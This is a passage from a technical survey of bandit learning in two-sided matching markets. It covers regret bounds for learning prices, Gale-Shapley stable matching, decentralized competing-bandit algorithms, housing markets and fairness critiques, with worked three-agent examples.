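By the lemma, the platform's chosen matching is the best one if the interval widths of its pairs add up to less than Δ. About N² ln(NT)/Δ² observations of each matched pair are enough to ensure this. There are on the order of N² pairs, so at most about N⁴ ln(NT)/Δ² rounds can include a pair with too few observations. Each such round can add regret of order N.

The platform can find the best matching and still set slightly wrong prices. At prices of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, A and owner 1 are indifferent between staying and leaving, so they would gain by leaving if the platform had overestimated A's utility from task 2 even slightly. The theorem therefore uses a modified version of MatchUCB that chooses prices with some slack. In the example, prices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 give A, B and C payoffs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and every unmatched pair would lose at least 0.1 by leaving.

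A positive gap always makes such slack possible. If the platform subtracts slightly less than Δ/M from the value of each of the M matched pairs, the same matching is still best. Prices that are stable for the reduced values remain stable when the platform returns the subtracted amount to each pair, which gives the pair a reason to stay.

The bound is very loose in small markets. With six participants, Δ = 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 950,000 before constants, although even the worst matching would lose only 9,000 in total value over those rounds. It has Δ² in the denominator because the analysis assumes the largest possible regret in every badly informed round. The lower bound for assignment, of order MK ln T/Δ on some instances, also applies here because Subset Instability is at least the lost value. When the two sides are equally large, this lower bound is of order N² ln T/Δ, far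 below the upper bound.

### Other ways to learn prices

When the goods are identical, one price can serve the whole market. Shapley and Shubik analyze a classic example with eight horses for sale and ten buyers, in which any price between $21 and $21.50 supports the same total gain of $57. *Double Auctions with Two-sided Bandit Feedback* (Basu and Sankararaman, 2022) studies a repeated market of this kind, in which buyers and sellers learn by trading what the good is worth to them. The traders bid according to their confidence bounds, and the auction sets the price by averaging.

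The regret in total value is of order ln T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest price gap. But the traders who should exchange goods can each have regret of order √T, because a small error in the price moves money between buyers and sellers without changing the total value. Traders who should stay out of the market each have regret of order ln T/Δ.

*Interactive Learning with Pricing for Optimal and Stable Allocations in Markets* (2022) combines a combinatorial bandit with item prices and bounds the lost welfare and the instability separately. *Learn to Match with No Regret* (2022) extends Subset Instability to reinforcement learning, where a market's state changes from one step to the next, and uses it to bound the participants' total regret.

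*Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis, 2025) adapts the subsidy measure to matched pairs who play a zero-sum game, with no payments between them. An agent's preferences depend on the value of each game, so agents have to learn how to play each game as well as which partner they prefer. With p agents on one side who have m actions each, and a agents on the other who have k actions each, the regret bound is of order √(pamkT), up to logarithmic factors.

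A platform learns much less if it can only post prices and see who accepts them. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) proves that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is constant with one buyer and one seller, and of order ln ln T with one seller and several buyers. With three sellers and three buyers, it is linear in T, even if the platform can post one price to sellers and another to buyers. MatchUCB avoids linear regret partly because, unlike this platform, it chooses who meets whom and sees a noisy value for each participant in a match instead of only a yes or no.

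## Stable matching without payments

Some markets have no payments that could persuade A to give up task 1. For example, a firm may assign shifts by seniority, and schools do not sell places to the highest bidder. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) introduced a bandit model of such markets. Agents learn how much each resource is worth to them from noisy rewards, while each resource has a fixed, known ranking of the agents. On an online labour platform, the agents could be employers who learn how well each worker does their tasks, and the workers could rank the employers by pay. If several agents apply to the same resource in a round, the highest-ranked agent gets the resource and the others receive no reward.

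A matching is stable if no agent and resource prefer each other to their current partners. Suppose the tasks in the three-agent example rank the agents as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | C | A | B |
| Task 3 | A | C | B |

The matching with the highest total (A2, B1, C3) is not stable, because A prefers task 1 and task 1 prefers A to B. A and task 1 are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. The same holds for C and task 2, which leaves B with task 3. The only stable matching is therefore A1, B3, C2, which is worth 1.7 per round, compared with 2.1 for the highest-total matching.

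When everyone knows their preferences, an algorithm published by Gale and Shapley in 1962 finds a stable matching. Each agent applies to its favourite resource. Each resource keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. In the example, A and B apply to task 1 and C applies to task 2. Task 1 rejects B, then task 2 does too, and B ends up with task 3.

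Each agent now has its own stable regret, the expected reward it loses over T rounds compared with always having its stable partner. Under the matching A2, B1, C3, A and C each lose 0.1 per round, while B gains 0.6. The three regrets sum to −0.4 per round, so total reward is higher than under the stable matching, but A and task 1 have a reason to leave their partners in every round. CombUCB1 learns to use this matching, so its bounds on lost total reward do not apply to stable regret.

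### Best, worst and any stable partner

A market can have several stable matchings. Liu and colleagues give an example with three agents, here called P, Q and R.

| Agent | Ranks the tasks | Task | Ranks the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | Q, R, P |
| Q | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | P, Q, R |
| R | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | R, P, Q |

R and task 3 are each other's first choice. There are two stable matchings: one gives the other two agents their favourite tasks (P1, Q2), and the other gives the remaining two tasks their favourite agents (P2, Q1). The Gale-Shapley algorithm returns the first, since it always matches each agent with the best task that agent has in any stable matching.

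Performance can therefore be measured by an agent's regret against its best stable partner, by its regret against its worst stable partner, or by the number of rounds in which the matching is not stable. If P always gets task 2, P has no regret against its worst stable partner but linear regret against its best. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) extends the two regret benchmarks to markets where agents and resources are not always available, so the best and worst stable partners can change from round to round.

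### Exploring first

The simplest method of Liu and colleagues is to explore and then commit. A platform rotates the agents through the resources until each agent has tried each resource h times. The agents then submit rankings based on their averages, and the platform runs the Gale-Shapley algorithm once and keeps the result. With a suitable h, each agent's regret against its best stable partner is at most of order

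K ln T / Δ²,

where Δ is the smallest difference, over all agents, between an agent's best stable partner and a resource it values less.

In the three-agent example, Δ is 0.1. For 10,000 rounds, the formula for h gives about 1,730 trials of every pair, so exploration takes more than half the run. During that time A loses about 1,210 and C loses about 350, but B gains about 1,390 because it values both other tasks more than its stable partner.

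The platform has to know T and Δ to choose h. A single learner who doesn't know Δ can explore for about T^(2/3) rounds and still have regret of that order. This approach fails in a market because one agent's small gap can cause a large loss for another.

### Optimistic rankings

The second method needs neither T nor Δ. In each round, every agent ranks the resources by their upper confidence bounds, and the platform runs the Gale-Shapley algorithm on these rankings. Liu and colleagues prove that each agent's regret against its worst stable partner is at most of order MK ln T / Δ², where Δ is now the smallest difference between any two resources for any agent.

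The proof bounds how often an agent's overestimate can make the matching unstable. If the matching is not truly stable, some agent holds resource k′ but prefers resource k, which would accept it. The platform leaves the agent and k unmatched only if the agent's index is higher for k′ than for k. The agent then observes k′, the resource it overrated. As with UCB1, this can happen only about 6 ln T / Δ² times for each combination of agent, k and k′.

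Optimism corrects unstable matchings, but it can leave the agents in a stable matching that is worse for some of them. Suppose R overrates task 1 and ranks it above task 3. R applies to task 1, which rejects P. P moves to task 2, which rejects Q. Q moves to task 1, which rejects R. R ends up with task 3 and loses nothing, but P and Q now have their second choices. R never gets to try task 1, so its index for that task never falls, and the same chain of rejections can recur in every round. If it does, P and Q have linear regret against their best stable partners.

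CombUCB1 does not have this problem because it tests any item whose reward it overestimates. In stable matching, however, an agent can test a resource only if the resource accepts it.

The method gives agents little reason to misreport. If everyone else submits rankings based on their confidence bounds, an agent's total reward can exceed what it would get from always matching with its best stable partner by at most order ln T, whatever it submits. When there are several stable matchings, Liu and colleagues leave open whether an agent could submit false rankings to earn much more than it would with its worst stable partner.

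### Why 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ²

In an example with two agents and two resources, both resources rank agent 1 first. Agent 1's mean reward is 0.51 from resource 1 and 0.50 from resource 2, while agent 2's mean rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. The stable matching gives each agent its favourite resource. If rewards are 0 or 1, agent 1 must try resource 2 about ln T / kl(0.50, 0.51) times to rule it out, which is about 5,000 ln T.

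| | Loss per trial | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.01 | 50 ln T |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 4,000 ln T |

The number of trials is of order ln T / Δ². The agent with the small gap loses only Δ per trial, so its regret is of the usual order ln T / Δ. The other agent loses a fixed amount per trial, so its regret is of order ln T / Δ².

A planner who maximized total reward would need only a few of these trials, because exchanging the resources loses 0.81 per round, which is large enough to detect that quickly. Agent 1's slight preference hardly affects the total, but a stable matching has to be consistent with it.

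Very small gaps are therefore much more harmful than in the earlier problems. Suppose all resources rank agent 1 first, and agent 1 is almost indifferent between two resources, one of which is agent 2's favourite and the other agent 3's. If the gap between them is below about 1/√T, T rounds are too few to learn which one agent 1 prefers. Each time agent 1 takes the wrong one, another agent loses a fixed amount. Some agent can then have regret linear in T, so no minimax bound of order √T is possible.

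*Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026) considers markets where the agents' values depend on circumstances that change every round, so tiny gaps can keep recurring. It uses approximately stable matchings as the benchmark instead. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026) gets around the problem by letting participants interview some potential partners before matching. They can then learn without using up a match, and regret need not grow with T.

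### Agents who apply on their own

Without a platform, each agent chooses where to apply and learns whether the resource accepted it. Agents do poorly if each runs UCB1 separately and treats a rejection as a reward of zero. *Dominate or Delete* (Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman, 2020) gives an example where agent 1 almost always occupies resource 1 and agent 2's only alternative is worth ε. Agent 2 then has to learn that ε is better than nothing, which leads to regret of order ln T / ε.

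Their algorithm, UCB-D3, is for markets where all resources rank the agents in the same order. This is called serial dictatorship, because the stable matching is the one that results if the agents choose in that order. The agents run UCB in phases that double in length. After each phase, they use collisions to signal which resource they used most, and lower-ranked agents avoid that resource in the next phase. Agents rebuild the list of resources to avoid after every phase, so an early mistake does not last. For the agent ranked j-th, the regret is at most of order

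(j − 1)(K + 1 − j) ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ.

The first agent has only the second term, since nobody can displace it.

Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, allow the resources to have any rankings and use the stronger benchmark, the best stable partner. Their algorithm has three phases:

1. The agents get distinct numbers by applying to resource 1, which accepts one new agent per round.
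2. They use these numbers to rotate through the resources without colliding, in stages that double in length. After each stage there is a check round, in which an agent applies for a resource only if it is confident of its ranking of its top M resources. When M resources have partners in the same check round, all agents know that they can stop exploring.
3. They carry out the Gale-Shapley algorithm through real applications, which takes at most M² rounds.

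An agent needs to know only its top M resources because the Gale-Shapley algorithm stops once M different resources have received an application. Each agent's regret is at most of order K ln T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap among any agent's top M + 1 resources.

This was the first polynomial bound on regret measured against each agent's best stable partner when the agents have no coordinator. A 2021 bound had a term exponential in a power of 1/Δ. At one setting of that algorithm's parameter, the term is 2¹⁰⁰ when the gap Δ is 0.1. For the newer bound, agents still have to know T and see which agent each resource accepted.

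### Stopping before the rankings are complete

In the three-agent example, C values tasks 1 and 3 equally. Kong and Li rule out ties. With a tie, C could never become confident of its ranking, so the agents would keep exploring. But the tie doesn't matter here, because C gets task 2 in the only stable matching.

In *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability*, Basu (2025) avoids such unnecessary comparisons. A matching is super-stable if, in every unmatched pair, the platform has learned enough to know that at least one side prefers its current partner. Such a matching is stable however the remaining comparisons turn out.

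In the example, the matching A1, C2, B3 gives tasks 1 and 2 the agents they rank first, so only task 3 would accept a new partner. If the platform knows the tasks' rankings, it therefore only has to learn that A prefers task 1 to task 3 and that C prefers task 2 to task 3.

In each round, Basu's algorithm looks for a super-stable matching and uses it if there is one. Otherwise it rotates the agents. The expected number of rounds without a stable matching is at most

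96K ln T / Δ_A² + a constant,

even if the resources also have to learn their preferences. To find Δ_A, take each set of comparisons that is enough to certify a stable matching and note its smallest gap. Δ_A is the largest of these smallest gaps. If C valued task 3 at 0.501 instead of 0.5, the smallest gap in the market would be 0.001, but Δ_A would still be about 0.1. The guarantee is for the worst stable partner, however, and it doesn't extend to the best.

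### Lower bounds under serial dictatorship

Sankararaman and colleagues proved that regret of order ln T / Δ² is unavoidable for some agents. Their proof covers agents without a coordinator in a serial dictatorship where each agent's stable partner is also its favourite resource. Write rⱼ for agent j's stable partner, μᵢ(r) for the mean reward of agent i from resource r, and δⱼ for the difference between agent j's favourite and its second choice. For Bernoulli rewards and any consistent algorithm, the regret Rⱼ(T) of agent j satisfies

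lim inf Rⱼ(T)/ln T ≥ δⱼ · Σ_{i<j} 1 / kl(μᵢ(rⱼ), μᵢ(rᵢ)), as T goes to infinity.

Each agent ranked above j has to try rⱼ often enough to rule it out. Only one agent can hold rⱼ at a time, so these rounds add up, and agent j loses at least δⱼ in each. Agent j also has to learn its own preferences, which gives a second lower bound of the usual kind. For some instances, the larger of the two is of order

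max((j − 1) ln T / Δ², K ln T / Δ).

The upper bound for UCB-D3 exceeds the lower bound by a factor of up to K. Part of the difficulty is that the lower bound assumes a displaced agent moves to its second choice, but without a coordinator the agent may not see the conflict coming and may earn nothing. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) closes the gap with an upper bound of order M ln T / Δ² + K ln T / Δ. Its algorithm eliminates resources for each agent in turn, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, which avoids excess exploration.

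Even the top-ranked agent can have more regret when agents distort probabilities. *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) proves a lower bound for this agent in which (1/Δ)^(2/α − 1) replaces the usual 1/Δ. The exponent α describes how smoothly agents distort probabilities, and the two terms are equal when α = 1.

### Who pays for exploration

A central platform has to run the same trials, but it can decide whom they displace. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) work out the exact limits of this choice in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*. They assume normally distributed rewards with variance 1, a known common ranking of the agents, and a platform that matches every agent in every round. Each agent must make at least (2/Δ²) ln T trials of every resource that no higher-ranked agent holds in the stable matching, other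 than its own stable partner, where Δ is the gap for that agent and resource.

Their main example has three agents, with agent 1 ranked first.

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The stable matching gives each agent the resource with the same number. Agent 1 must try resource 2 about 200 ln T times and resource 3 about 2 ln T times. Agent 2 must try resource 3 about 200 ln T times. Agent 3 gets the remaining resource, so it has nothing to learn.

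If the platform runs the two long series of trials at the same time, agent 3 gets resource 1, which is worthless to it. Running them separately lets the platform give agent 3 a resource it likes, but agent 2 then has to spend the first series on resource 1. The table gives the regret divided by ln T.

| Schedule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
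| Separately | 22 | 222 | 2.02 | 246.02 |

The totals are almost equal, but some of the regret shifts from agent 3 to agent 2. Xu and colleagues prove that the platform can achieve any mixture of the two schedules without knowing the means in advance, and that no consistent policy can improve on these mixtures for one agent without raising another's regret. Their exact results cover every market of this kind in which each agent's stable partner is its favourite. The trials are necessary even with a central platform, so poor coordination does not explain the factor 1/Δ².

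The results are asymptotic. In simulations of this example over ten million rounds, a practical version of the policy had a median total regret nearly 1.5 times the formula's value. A simpler rule, in which each agent in turn takes the remaining resource with the highest KL-UCB index, had similar total regret but gave the platform no control over who bears it.

### Lower bounds for general rankings

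If the resources rank the agents differently, a lower bound on regret against the worst stable partner is not very meaningful. Unstable matchings can give agents more than their worst stable partners do, so a platform might reach negative regret without ever finding a stable matching. Basu therefore bounds the expected number of rounds without a stable matching.

The bound covers a central platform, Bernoulli rewards and learning on both sides. Every consistent policy has at least c ln T unstable rounds in the limit, where c solves a minimization problem, as in the lower bound of Combes and colleagues for assignment. Here, c is the smallest number of unstable rounds, relative to ln T, that gives the platform enough evidence against every alternative set of means that agrees with the true means on all pairs in stable matchings but makes each of those matchings unstable.

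In the earlier example with gaps of 0.01 and 0.8, c is at least 5,000. For a run of T = 10,000 rounds, the asymptotic formula would then give at least 46,000 unstable rounds, so it applies only to much longer runs.

In some markets c is zero. If P and Q were alone with tasks 1 and 2, both possible matchings would be stable, so the platform could not make a mistake by this measure, even if it gave both agents their second choice in every round. Avoiding unstable matchings can therefore be much easier than finding the best stable partners.

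### Trading what the agents already own

In a housing market, the resources have no preferences, but each agent starts out owning one of them. *Bandit Learning in Housing Markets* (Lin, 2025) studies agents who learn what the houses are worth to them by trying them out. The benchmark is the core, defined here as an allocation where no group of agents could make some of its members better off and none worse off by trading only the houses they started with. If no agent is indifferent between two houses, exactly one such allocation exists.

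The top trading cycles algorithm finds it. Each agent points to the owner of its favourite house. At least one cycle must form, and the agents in it trade and leave. The others repeat the process with the remaining houses. Suppose A, B and C initially own tasks 2, 3 and 1. A and B both want task 1, so they point to C, while C wants task 2 and points to A. A and C trade, and B keeps task 3. The result is again A1, C2, B3, with ownership used in place of the tasks' rankings.

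Lin gives an algorithm for M agents who know the number of rounds T and have no coordinator. The agents explore the houses in rotation and then carry out the trades. Each agent's regret is at most of order M ln T / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between any two houses for any agent.

The lower bound for one agent is of the same order in some markets. Consider a market where all agents belong to a single trading cycle and get their favourite house in the core. Suppose M − 1 of them value the house the remaining agent gets in the core only Δ less than their own. Each has to try that house about ln T / Δ² times. They cannot share these trials, because nobody gets a house that several agents request, so the remaining agent loses a fixed amount in each of about M ln T / Δ² rounds. Lin states the bound for agents without a coordinator, but the same count applies to a central platform, which can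 also give the house to only one agent per round.

A centralized version doesn't need to know T. The agents submit rankings based on upper confidence bounds, and the platform runs top trading cycles in every round. Lin states the same upper bound for this version, but the proof has a gap because it counts only an agent's own ranking mistakes. Suppose two agents should exchange houses, and the second only slightly prefers the first one's house. Whenever the second agent mistakenly ranks its own house above the first agent's, it keeps its house, and the first agent misses the exchange even if its own ranking is correct. Counting every agent's mistakes repairs the proof but gives a bound of order M² ln T / Δ².

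### Stability at the expense of welfare

In the three-agent example, requiring stability reduces the total from 2.1 to 1.7, but the loss can be much larger. In the earlier example of two players and two channels, one player's refusal to exchange left a total of 0.02 instead of 1. If channel 1 ranks that player higher, the matching with a total of 0.02 is the only stable one.

Cen and Shah (2022) object in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners* that platforms could use stability to excuse such outcomes, or to excuse leaving some agents with linear regret. They prove that a platform whose matching is stable under its current estimates in every round can guarantee neither high total welfare nor logarithmic regret for every agent against its best stable partner. The example of P and Q shows how the regret guarantee can fail.

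One reply is that the matchings don't need to be stable while the platform is learning. Explore-then-commit and the algorithm of Kong and Li use unstable matchings during exploration and give every agent logarithmic regret against its best stable partner. This doesn't help with welfare, since the final matching is still stable.

Cen and Shah respond by reintroducing payments. In each matched pair, the agent who values the match more pays the other so that each gets half of the joint value. Everyone then ranks potential partners by joint value, so the pair with the highest joint value is always a mutual first choice. Removing that pair and repeating the argument shows that there is only one stable matching. Its total value is at least half of the maximum possible, because each chosen pair rules out at most two pairs of the best matching, neither of which is worth more. All agents have logarithmic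 regret.

If the numbers in the three-agent example are joint values, this rule selects A1, then C2, then B3, which is again worth 1.7. B receives 0.1 and the owner of task 1 receives 0.45, although together they could create 0.8. If they could negotiate, B would offer the owner more than half of that value, and both would gain. The fixed split prevents this, so a matching can be stable here but not under the flexible prices of the previous section.

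The fairness guarantee is also limited. Cen and Shah call an outcome fair if regret grows logarithmically for every agent or for none. By this definition, A's 0.45 per round and B's 0.1 are fair, since both get what their stable partner offers. Other costs may not benefit the agents. If each participant had to spend exactly what a match is worth to it, every matching would be stable because nobody could gain by leaving. *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2024) considers utilitarian objectives, which prioritize total welfare, and Rawlsian objectives, which prioritize the worst-off agent.
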